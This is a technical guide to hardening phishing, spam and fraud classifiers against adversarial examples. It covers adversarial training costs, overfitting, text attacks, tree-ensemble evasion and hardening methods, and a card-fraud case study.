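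*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.28% to 46.98% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 84.02%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, TRADES did worse on both measures. The paper also tested its own addition to the network, which rescales the network's internal signals. With plain training, this addition raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3 points under AutoAttack, which shows why such comparisons need a strong attack.

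A higher β should favour robustness over clean accuracy, but the effect depends on the network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* tests different values of β on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Raising β from 2 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and AutoAttack accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. Robustness was highest at a β of 3, whereas earlier researchers had found 5 best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate RobustBench. A team should therefore tune β on its own model instead of copying a published value.

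More training data can help more than any of these settings. Wu and colleagues added 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to CIFAR-10's training images. With only the original images, their transformer was 77.16% accurate on clean images and 56.85% accurate under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images were generated, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other networks may gain less. Copying this approach for phishing would require a generator that makes realistic pages with reliable labels, so collecting more real pages may be easier.

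The team can start from the deployed weights (fine-tuning) or from random ones. It makes sense to try fine-tuning first because it takes less computation and the model already performs its task. But an ordinary model may rely heavily on patterns that attackers can exploit, and a short run may not change that. Long runs help when there is plenty of data. Wu and colleagues raised a transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52% by training for 6,000 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 2,000. A practical rule is to fine-tune until robust accuracy on held-out data stops improving, and to train from scratch only if the result is too low.

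### What training costs

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the weight gradient. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with K attack steps takes K + 1 of each per batch. FGSM training, which uses one attack step, therefore takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, seven-step PGD about 8 times as much and ten-step PGD about 11 times. TRADES also processes the clean inputs, so with ten steps it takes about 12 times as much.

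Even PGD training is practical on a small model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes tests in which PGD training of a small image network took about two hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods. A phishing detector with 30 features would need far less time. The largest runs take much longer. Wu and colleagues trained their best transformer for 10,000 epochs at 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

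Using each backward pass to compute both the input gradient and the weight gradient saves time. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) describes an earlier method that updates the inputs and the weights at the same time, so the attack adds almost no computation. In Pan's comparison, this method matched plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, at about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, but fell 3.5 points behind on Tiny ImageNet.

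### Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting

Most methods that need less compute use a single attack step, which can cause *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to every attack except the one used in training. Pan recorded this during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, when accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The network still resisted FGSM and its clean accuracy rose, so the failure did not appear in the usual training records.

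The network learns to defeat the particular step the attack takes. Teymourian and colleagues examined a collapsed model trained with a fixed budget of 8/255. FGSM steps of 6/255 did little damage, but steps of 2/255 often fooled it. A robust model can't do this, because any change within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. The loss had become so uneven around each input that a single long step skipped the smaller changes that fooled the model.

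The same researchers propose an early warning that compares the direction of the input gradient before and after the attack step. It adds almost no computation, because training already produces nearly everything needed to calculate both directions. In a linear filter, the two directions are identical. In the network the researchers studied, they began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

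Remedies include random starting points, variable step sizes and extra penalties in the loss. Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse. When accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best, the program replaces the current weights with the average. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255 for this method and some of those Pan compared it with.

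| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| NuAT, one step with an added penalty | 50.10% | 14.41% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% |

Good single-step methods can thus match PGD with averaged weights in roughly half the training time, but they are less dependable. NuAT is among the best on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. FGSM with a random start varied by more than 5 points between runs on CIFAR-10.

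None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with Pan's method collapsed, but four runs are too few to show that it is reliable, since they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The result also depends on the threshold. In one run, a limit of 8 points caught the collapse and the final accuracy was 50.61%. With a limit of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. For a team that will train a model only a few times, PGD with averaged weights is the safer choice.

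*Robust overfitting* is slower than catastrophic overfitting and also affects training with many attack steps. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts its gradual decline in robust accuracy with the sudden drop to near zero in catastrophic overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a typical case, a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. Its robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate was first reduced, at epoch 100, and then fell over the following epochs.

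Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this failure either. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the network memorises irrelevant details of its training examples. It still classifies unaltered test inputs correctly, but smaller changes are enough to fool it.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out data after every epoch and keeping the best checkpoint. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, after noticing that the error on adversarial validation examples was still changing when the ordinary validation error had levelled off. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that the Muon optimiser reached a given level of robustness in fewer epochs than rival optimisers but still overfitted later, and recommends early stopping. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*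 describes a different training attack that avoided robust overfitting, but the best checkpoint from this method was only about as good as those from standard methods with early stopping.

The same measurement detects most cases of catastrophic overfitting, provided the attack has enough steps. In one of Pan's collapsed models, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the model. Testing 1,000 held-out images with ten-step PGD after each epoch adds about a tenth to the compute needed for FGSM training on the other 49,000. This check can still miss a collapse, as one of Pan's runs collapsed on the test images while its validation score stayed high. The team should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again with a stronger attack and fresh data.

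### Text and other discrete inputs

PGD assumes that features can change by small amounts, which isn't true of text. A text classifier splits a message into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers, in a table. The rest of the network is a smooth function of these numbers, so it has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but not with respect to the tokens themselves, because no token is partway between two others.

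One solution is to run the attack on the embeddings. The program looks up each word's embedding, alters it within a budget, and trains the network on the result with the original label. This needs little new code and takes the same amount of computation as adversarial training on images. But most of the altered embeddings don't correspond to any word, so the network learns to resist inputs that no attacker can send.

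For example, suppose the word "verify" has the embedding (0.6, 0.5) and the filter scores it with the weights (2, −1) from the worked example. Two other words could replace it in a phishing message:

- "confirm", at (0.55, 0.45), with a score of 0.65
- "check", at (0.2, 0.6), with a score of −0.2

With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the worst altered embedding is (0.5, 0.6), which has a score of 0.4 and matches no word. The budget includes "confirm", which hardly changes the score, but not "check", which changes the classification. A budget of 0.4 would include "check", but also many points that match no word and possibly words with quite different meanings.

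Embedding training can also fail if the budget is fixed and the network can adjust its embeddings, because it can enlarge them until the permitted changes become insignificant. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same effect when they applied adversarial changes to internal layers whose values had no upper limit. Keeping the embeddings at a fixed scale, or not updating them during adversarial training, should prevent this.

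The alternative is to search over real substitutions. The team lists the edits an attacker could make, such as synonyms, deletions, misspellings and lookalike characters, and the program looks for the most damaging ones. Trying every option is slow because a 100-word message with ten possible replacements per word has 1,000 single edits to test. The gradient can shorten the search by providing an estimate of how much each replacement will raise the loss. The estimate is the dot product of the gradient for the word's embedding and the difference between the new embedding and the old one.

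In the example, the estimated increases are 0.02 for "confirm" and 0.30 for "check". The true increases are 0.02 and 0.40, so the estimates rank the words correctly but understate the larger increase. The program can therefore use one backward pass to rank all 1,000 edits, run the model on the ten with the highest estimates, and train on the one with the largest true increase.

The LSTM spam filter that Hotoğlu and colleagues attacked coped well with synonyms but badly with deletions and unknown tokens. Adversarial training for this filter should therefore start with deletions and unknown tokens, which are both easy to generate without gradients. Training it only on small changes to embeddings, or only on synonyms, would concentrate on the attack it already resists.

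The same approach works for features that are present or absent, such as a security certificate or the HTML elements that Chrome's content model checks for. The program uses the gradient to rank the possible changes, then tests and trains on those an attacker could make.

### What adversarial training achieves

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimates how much clean accuracy image classifiers lose through adversarial training. It compares each of 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. RobustBench's own results show how much protection is possible, but not this loss of accuracy.

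| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Lost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

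For 94 of these 184 comparisons, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model with the same architecture and used a related model instead. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact match. The ordinary models were also trained by other people, so other differences in training may explain some of the gap in accuracy. But an experiment without this problem gives a similar figure for CIFAR-10. The network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points.

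The best models lose less accuracy. *VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10 under L∞, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. However, RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced, which is 73.10% for MeanSparse. By that measure, it ranks second, behind a model with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. An undefended network on the same leaderboard gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0.0% under attack.

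MeanSparse is the top-ranked model with an extra operation added, and the correction removes that operation's entire apparent gain. The operation seemed to add 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but it lost 0.6 under an attack designed to get around it. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% at worst, compared with 42.66% for the model it builds on. On both datasets, the protection came from adversarial training, and the added operation gave no lasting benefit.

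The leaderboard doesn't include every strong model. Wu and colleagues' best transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, so a model can have both high clean accuracy and the best available robustness on CIFAR-10 if the team training it has enough data and computing power. An attacker who stays within the budget still succeeds on about a quarter of the images.

Attacks succeed less often when the attacker can't see the model. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained correctly classified 45.8% of images when attackers used its own gradients (a white-box attack), and 64.2% when they made the examples on a separately trained copy. Hardening a model that only runs on a server may therefore give more protection in practice than white-box figures suggest, as long as attackers can't query it freely.

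All these figures come from image classifiers, and a phishing filter could lose more or less clean accuracy. The loss matters more for a phishing filter because most pages are legitimate. If a million page visits include 1,000 to phishing pages, and hardening makes the filter wrongly flag an extra 1% of the legitimate visits, it adds almost 10,000 false alarms. In Chrome's design, the server-side check would stop many of these before the user saw a warning, but the server would have to process them all.

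## Hardening tree ensembles and other models without gradients

Adversarial training uses gradients with respect to the inputs to find attacks, and gradients with respect to the model's parameters to update it. A tree ensemble is a step function, so neither gradient is useful. For example, moving a test from "more than 55% outside links" to "more than 55.1%" usually changes no answer on the training data, so the slope of the loss doesn't show which way to move the threshold. Training programs instead score the possible thresholds on each feature and keep the best one. To harden a tree ensemble, a team therefore has to change either the training data or the way the program scores thresholds.

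### Why trees are easy to fool

A model without a gradient still makes mistakes, although one method of finding them is unavailable. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) compared seven classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of ordinary test images, which was as good as the neural network. But they were consistently the easiest to fool, whether the change to an image was measured by the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm), the total change (L1), L2 or L∞.

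Much of this weakness comes from how training programs choose thresholds. The programs account for which side of a threshold each example falls on, but not how far away it is. Suppose a classifier makes a single split on one feature, and an attacker can change that feature by up to 0.5. The classifier labels values at or above the threshold as positive.

- The negatives are at 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9.
- The positives are at 3.1, 5.0 and 6.0.

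A split at 3.0 classifies all 6 points correctly on clean data, so ordinary training selects it. Under attack it gets only 4 right, because the attacker can raise 2.9 to 3.4 and lower 3.1 to 2.6. A split at 4.0 always misclassifies the positive at 3.1, but it gets the other 5 points right with or without an attack, because the attacker can't raise 2.9 above 3.4 or lower 5.0 below 4.5. Hardening has to change the training program so that it selects 4.0 instead of 3.0.

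### Finding adversarial examples without a gradient

A tree ensemble gives the same score to every input that reaches the same leaves, so an attacker can search through combinations of leaves instead of following a gradient. The two-tree filter described earlier has four combinations, because its link tree gives 0.9 or −0.6 and its word tree gives 0.2 or −0.7. The options for the phishing page at (0.60, 0.30) are as follows.

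| Outside links | Legitimate words | Sum | Verdict | Smallest L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.55 | 0.35 or less | 1.1 | Phishing | None |
| Above 0.55 | Above 0.35 | 0.2 | Phishing | Just over 0.05 |
| 0.55 or less | 0.35 or less | −0.4 | Legitimate | 0.05 |
| 0.55 or less | Above 0.35 | −1.3 | Legitimate | About 0.07 |

The best attack lowers the share of outside links by 0.05 and doesn't change the words. Listing every combination of leaves is impossible for a real ensemble, since 200 trees with 16 leaves each have up to 16²⁰⁰ combinations.

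**Exact search.** Kantchelian and colleagues turned the problem into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard form of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false, and each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. Three sets of constraints then describe a valid attack:

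1. Tests on the same feature must agree. A value below 0.3, for example, is also below 0.5.
2. Each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and it must match the results of the tests above it.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to the wrong verdict.

A commercial solver looks for the smallest change that satisfies all three constraints. If it finishes, no change smaller than the one it found can fool the model. The team can add other constraints, such as requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no features to be true.

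Exact search is slow. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether an ensemble assigns any input a given label is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every ensemble. Solvers can handle many real models, but on an MNIST model (handwritten digits in ten classes) with 200 trees per class, exact search took 375 seconds per image.

**Greedy search over neighbouring leaves.** Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, give up the guarantee in return for speed. Their attack starts from any input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original:

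1. Record which leaf the current input reaches in each tree.
2. List the combinations that differ in exactly one tree and that some real input could reach.
3. Among those that still give the wrong verdict, pick the one closest to the original input.
4. Repeat until no neighbour is closer.

On the two-tree filter, an attack might start at (0.50, 0.40), where the sum is −1.3. Changing the leaf in the word tree gives −0.4, which still evades detection and allows a smaller change to the input. Changing the leaf in the link tree gives 0.2, which the filter flags. The attack moves to (0.55, 0.30) and stops there, which is the best answer in the table. In larger ensembles the attack can stop too early, but each step is quick because it checks only trees whose thresholds prevent the input from moving closer to the original.

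On the MNIST model, this attack took 0.237 seconds per image and found changes about twice the smallest possible size. Three attacks that only query the model took 1.8 to 4.4 seconds and found changes 4 to 14 times the minimum. Tests that rely on these weaker attacks will therefore overstate a tree ensemble's robustness.

**Smoothing the splits.** In *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022) make a smooth copy of the ensemble and attack that with gradients. In place of a yes-or-no test, the copy follows both branches and weights them by how far the feature is from the threshold v:

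weight of the upper branch = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − v) / (τσ)))

Here σ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, and τ, the temperature, sets the amount of smoothing. In the link tree, x is 0.60 and v is 0.55. If τσ is 0.05, the upper branch gets a weight of 0.73. The smoothed tree then outputs 0.50 instead of the true 0.90, but its slope is 5.9, which an attack can easily follow. If τσ is 0.005, the output is almost exactly 0.90, but the slope falls to 0.014. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the copy more accurate but nearly removes the gradient. On a set of German credit records, the highest temperature tested did poorly because many of the resulting examples did not fool the original trees. Every example therefore needs to be checked on the original model.

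The smoothed attack is strong when its temperatures are well chosen. Castiglione and colleagues let it move each feature by up to 20 percentile points, measured on the training data. It cut the accuracy of a random forest that diagnoses breast cancer from 95.4% to 7.4%, whereas random changes of the same size cut it only to 89.9%. The attack was more than ten times as fast as one query-based rival and over 100 times as fast as another, a genetic algorithm. But the genetic algorithm was sometimes much stronger. It reduced an XGBoost model's accuracy on the German credit records to 25%, compared with 42% for the smoothed attack. Adding random noise to the smoothed attack's gradient steps lowered the model's accuracy to 36%.

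### Adding adversarial examples and retraining

The simplest way to harden a tree ensemble is black-box augmentation, which needs only an attack and the ordinary training program:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Attack its training examples within the chosen budget.
3. Add the altered copies to the training set with their original, correct labels.
4. Retrain the model on the combined set.
5. Attack the new model on held-out data, and repeat from step 2 if robust accuracy is still rising.

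The same procedure works for nearest-neighbour classifiers, hand-built scoring systems with adjustable weights, and neural networks that the team can retrain only through a closed tool.

In the one-feature example, augmentation can fail when the added copies are changed too little. Many attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they would move the negative at 2.9 to 3.0 and the positive at 3.1 to 2.99. With these two copies added, a split at 3.05 gets 7 of 8 examples right and beats the split at 4.0, which gets 6. The threshold moves by only 0.05, and an attacker with a budget of 0.5 still succeeds. The copies should therefore use the full budget, even when a smaller change would fool the current model.

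The other problem is that training mixes clean and altered examples. Suppose the team adds a full-budget altered copy of each of the six examples. The split at 3.0 then classifies 6 clean examples and 4 altered ones correctly, while the split at 4.0 classifies 5 of each correctly. Both get 10 of 12 right, so training doesn't favor the robust split. Giving the altered copies more weight would break the tie but lower clean accuracy somewhat.

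The right settings also depend on the model. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that augmentation on phishing data made an XGBoost model much more robust but a random forest slightly less robust.

Kantchelian and colleagues introduced *adversarial boosting*, which makes new adversarial examples throughout training. Boosting adds one tree at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Before adding each tree, their program altered all 11,876 training images to fool the current ensemble, changing at most 28 of the 784 pixels in each. It then fitted the new tree to the original and altered images together. To make this practical, the attack repeatedly changes the single pixel with the largest effect on the score, which it finds by visiting each node of each tree at most once. Over 1,000 rounds, the program made more than 11 million adversarial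 examples but never trained on more than 24,000 images at a time.

The hardened model needed trees six levels deep instead of four, but its test error fell slightly, from 0.25% to 0.20%. It became the hardest of all the models to fool by changing a few pixels, but by every other measure (L1, L2 and L∞) it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees.

This failure has two possible causes. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that boosting never revises a finished tree, so examples from late rounds affect only late trees and the weak early trees remain in the ensemble. The other possible cause is that the training attack limited only the number of pixels it changed, while the L∞ test allowed small changes to every pixel. Later results suggest that this mismatch was the main cause. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and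 Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) used the same round-by-round scheme on the same two digits but trained with an L∞ attack. Robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 rose from 10.4% to 84.9%, even though boosting still never revised the early trees. Clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 97.7%.

### Choosing each split for its worst case

Chen and colleagues harden the trees without generating any adversarial examples. Their training program scores each possible split by how well it does after the attacker has made the most damaging changes:

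1. For a given feature and threshold, find the examples within ε of the threshold. Only these can change sides.
2. Work out which changes of side would lower the split's score the most.
3. Record that lowest score.
4. Repeat for every feature and threshold, and choose the split with the highest recorded score.

Solving step 2 exactly is slow because each example near the threshold may stay or move independently. For boosted trees, the program tries only four cases: none of the nearby examples move, all go right, all go left, or all swap sides.

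In the one-feature example, the score is the number of correct answers. The points within 0.5 of a split at 3.0 are 2.9 and 3.1. The four cases give 6, 5, 5 and 4 correct answers, so the split scores 4, the lowest of these. No points lie within 0.5 of a split at 4.0, so all four cases give 5, and the program chooses 4.0. Real boosting programs score splits by the reduction in loss, but they compare them in the same way.

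The method protects every tree from the first round, which avoids the weakness that Chen and colleagues saw in adversarial boosting. But it can't repair finished trees, so the team has to rebuild the ensemble from the original training data. The ensemble also needs deeper trees to keep its accuracy on some datasets.

Chen and colleagues measured the average L∞ change needed to fool each model, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows four of their eleven boosted models. The training budget is the ε used to choose the splits.

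| Dataset | Training budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, hardened | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.1 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| Web spam | 0.05 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| cod-rna genetic data | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |

Hardening produced large gains on images without reducing accuracy. On web spam, the closest of these tasks to phishing detection, the attacker needed changes twice as large to fool the hardened model, but the model made about twice as many errors on clean pages. On cod-rna, the hardened model lost 8.5 points of accuracy and gained little robustness, probably because a budget of 0.2 was too large for that data.

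These distances come from a query-based attack, so they may be too high. For models that separate 2s from 6s, exact search showed that the true average distance was 0.064 for the ordinary model, compared with the query attack's 0.168, and 0.315 for the hardened model, compared with 0.406. The query attack therefore made both models look safer than they were, and in this case it also understated the benefit of hardening.

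Treant, a tree-building algorithm that Calzavara and colleagues published in 2020, applies the same principle to a different kind of attacker. The defender lists the edits an attacker can make, sets a total budget, and specifies how much of it each edit uses. This suits business data better than a single ε for all features. The algorithm carries constraints down the tree so that later splits can't allow an attack that earlier splits had ruled out.

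### Training stumps and trees with a guarantee

For some ensembles, the training program can compute the worst case exactly instead of approximating it. Andriushchenko and Hein start with *stumps*, which are trees with a single test each. Let y be +1 for phishing and −1 for legitimate, and let F(x) be the sum of the stumps' outputs. The verdict is correct when the margin, y × F(x), is above zero. An L∞ budget limits each feature separately and each stump uses only one feature, so the attacker's best change to one feature doesn't depend on the others:

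worst margin = sum over features k of [ smallest value of y × (sum of the stumps on k) when feature k moves by at most ε ]

The output of the stumps on a feature changes only at their thresholds, so the program only needs to check the intervals between them that the attacker can reach. If the worst margin is above zero, no attack within the budget can succeed on that input.

The two-tree filter consists of two stumps, with thresholds 0.05 away from the phishing page's feature values. At a budget of 0.04, the attacker can't reach either threshold, so the worst margin is 1.1 and the attacker can't change the page's classification. At 0.06, the attacker can reach both, and the worst margin is −0.6 − 0.7 = −1.3.

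Deeper trees test several features at once, which makes the exact answer impractical to compute during training. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore find the lowest value the attacker can reach in each tree separately and add these values. The sum can be lower than the true worst case because two trees may need opposite changes to reach their minimums. Suppose a page has 60% outside links and two trees each give it 0.5. One drops to −0.3 if the share falls to 55%, and the other drops to −0.3 if it rises above 65%. No single edit does both, so the true worst case is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the page is safe. Adding the separate minimums gives −0.6, so the method can't certify the page. It may therefore fail to certify a robust input, but it never certifies a vulnerable one.

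Training uses the same calculation. For each possible threshold, the program finds the leaf values that minimise the total worst-case loss, or the upper bound on it, over the training examples. This is easy because the loss has a single lowest point in those values. After building each tree, the program prunes any branches that don't help, so every new tree lowers the bound for the whole ensemble.

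Andriushchenko and Hein compared the main approaches on boosted trees of depth 4 and used exact search to measure robust accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Ordinary | Adversarial boosting | Worst-case splits | Bounded training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3% / 19.0% | 100% / 73.0% | 99.3% / 86.9% | 99.3% / 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3% / 44.8% | 73.4% / 53.2% | 77.9% / 59.7% | 72.7% / 64.3% |
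| cod-rna, 0.025 | 96.6% / 62.4% | 89.1% / 75.2% | 89.8% / 75.8% | 93.1% / 78.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.6% / 10.4% | 97.7% / 84.9% | 99.5% / 93.1% | 99.3% / 96.2% |
| Two traffic signs, 8/255 | 99.1% / 94.0% | 99.0% / 91.6% | 98.5% / 90.3% | 97.4% / 95.3% |

Bounded training produced the most robust model on all eight datasets in the study, including these five. It usually lowered clean accuracy, by 4.6 points on diabetes. On the traffic signs, the ordinary model was already fairly robust at such a small budget, and both adversarial boosting and worst-case splits reduced its robustness. A team should therefore measure the robustness of its existing model before hardening it.

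In the digit images, most pixels are fully black or fully white, with values of 0 or 1. The ordinary ensemble and the adversarially boosted one often split very close to those values, so a tiny change in brightness can push a pixel across the threshold. With bounded training, almost all the splits lay between 0.3 and 0.7, where a perturbation budget below 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel across them. An engineer can check a tree model for thresholds too close to common input values by plotting them against the data.

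The guarantee covers only the stated budget and norm, and trees remain poor image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, bounded training gave 41.5% clean accuracy and 25.3% robust accuracy, far below the adversarially trained networks described earlier. Bounded training also takes longer than ordinary training. In the worst case, doubling the number of training examples quadruples the time, whereas XGBoost's time only slightly more than doubles. For stumps, bounded training took about a quarter as long as exact training and gave almost the same robust accuracy, so exact training is rarely worth the extra time. Researchers are still studying training speed, for example in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025).

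### Budgets that fit tabular data

Most of these experiments gave every feature the same budget, which suits both business tables and web pages poorly. A model hardened this way loses accuracy to resist changes that nobody can make, yet remains vulnerable to easy changes that exceed the budget.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) argues that the attacker's budget should be measured in money. For each feature, the defender lists what it costs to change one value into another, and the attacker may make any set of changes whose total cost stays within the budget. Costs can differ by direction, and an impossible change has an infinite cost. For example, anyone can switch to a Gmail address, but some older email providers no longer accept new users.

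Features also constrain one another. In network traffic, the number of packets limits the possible number of bytes, so changing each column independently can produce records that no real connection could generate. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that their attacks ignored such limits. Training on impossible records wastes some of the model's capacity, and testing on them can make a model look weaker than it is. The remedy is to build the limits into the attack, either as constraints in exact search or as a check that discards invalid candidates.

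The direction of the attack also matters. Phishers want phishing pages to look legitimate, but few people try to make legitimate pages look like phishing. If only the positives in the one-feature example can move, the split at 3.0 classifies 6 of 6 points correctly without an attack and 5 of 6 under attack, so it is at least as good as the split at 4.0 in both cases. A split at 2.5 catches every positive even under attack, but it wrongly flags the negative at 2.9. Assuming that attacks could go in either direction would have led the team to choose a split that always misses a phishing page.

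Such budgets are easier to build into some methods than others. With augmentation, the team only has to change the attack, because the model trains on whatever examples the attack produces. Worst-case splitting can use a separate ε for each feature, as Chen and colleagues note. Castiglione and colleagues set limits by percentile, which adjusts for differences in scale but not for how hard each feature is to change. A domain's age, for example, might be as hard to move by 20 percentile points as by 80.

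Kireev and colleagues also use a neural network to harden trees on categorical data, such as countries or email providers. They train the network so that its first layer turns each category into a list of numbers that is robust to changes an attacker can afford. They then merge some of these lists, because passing them on unmerged did little for robustness, and train ordinary trees on the result. The trees need no adversarial training, and they were more robust than those from earlier methods on the researchers' cost-based benchmark.

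### A fraud detector hardened against costed attacks

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, combined most of these ideas at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. They used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. They trained on the first ten weeks of payments, validated on the next four and tested on the last six. The classifier was a tree ensemble built with LightGBM, a boosting library similar to XGBoost, and used features that experts had designed for a production system.

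Many of those features summarise a card's or a merchant's history, such as the number of payments made with a card in the past 24 hours. A fraudster can't set that number directly, but can wait a few hours or use another card. The attack therefore alters the raw payment and updates the summaries to match. Some updates are exact. For example, if a card's payments in the past hour total 1,200 and the attacker cuts the current one from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Changes in timing are harder to account for because they alter which payments fall within each period. For these, the researchers used average values for busy merchants and trained separate models to estimate the effect on features with few payments. They dropped the features that these models estimated poorly, which hardly affected the classifier.

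After interviewing fraud experts, they gave each kind of change a cost, scaled so that making all of them at their maximum costs 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The training loop started from an ordinary classifier. In each round, the program altered 5% of the fraudulent payments in the training set to lower their fraud scores, within a cost limit. It replaced the originals with the altered versions and continued boosting until performance on the validation set stopped improving. It then attacked all the fraudulent payments in the validation set to decide whether to run another round. The attack tried values for every feature and made the best single change each time, which fooled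 the classifier more often than random search or changing features in random order. Altering more than 5% of the frauds sped up early progress but led to a similar final result.

The main measure was the average share of fraud caught at false-alarm rates of up to 1%, where fraud teams usually operate. The ordinary classifier scored 0.42. Moderate attacks lowered its score by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage. When there was no attack, the hardened classifiers scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary one, a drop of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, and training on the most aggressive attacks caused the largest drop.

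Training against a larger attack budget did not always help. Classifiers trained with a budget of 30, which rules out changing cards, resisted small attacks better than those trained with higher budgets. Budgets of 65 and 82 gave similar results because both allow the same kinds of change. The training budget should therefore be based on what fraudsters can afford. A team that expects mostly changes to amounts and locations would lose protection by training against stolen-card swaps.

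The study is good evidence that augmentation works on a large production-style dataset. But the test attacks used the same kinds of change and the same costs as the training attacks, and the researchers call those costs illustrative. They did not test the classifier on payments from fraudsters who had adapted to it. The search also used the classifier's exact scores, which most fraudsters never see, so real attackers might do less damage to both classifiers.

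### What current software supports

Augmentation is the easiest method to adopt because it works with unmodified XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox provides query-based attacks that run on tree ensembles and an attack for single scikit-learn decision trees. It also includes a verification method that gives a lower bound on the change needed to make an ensemble misclassify an input. The toolbox's adversarial training doesn't support trees, so the team has to write the retraining loop itself.

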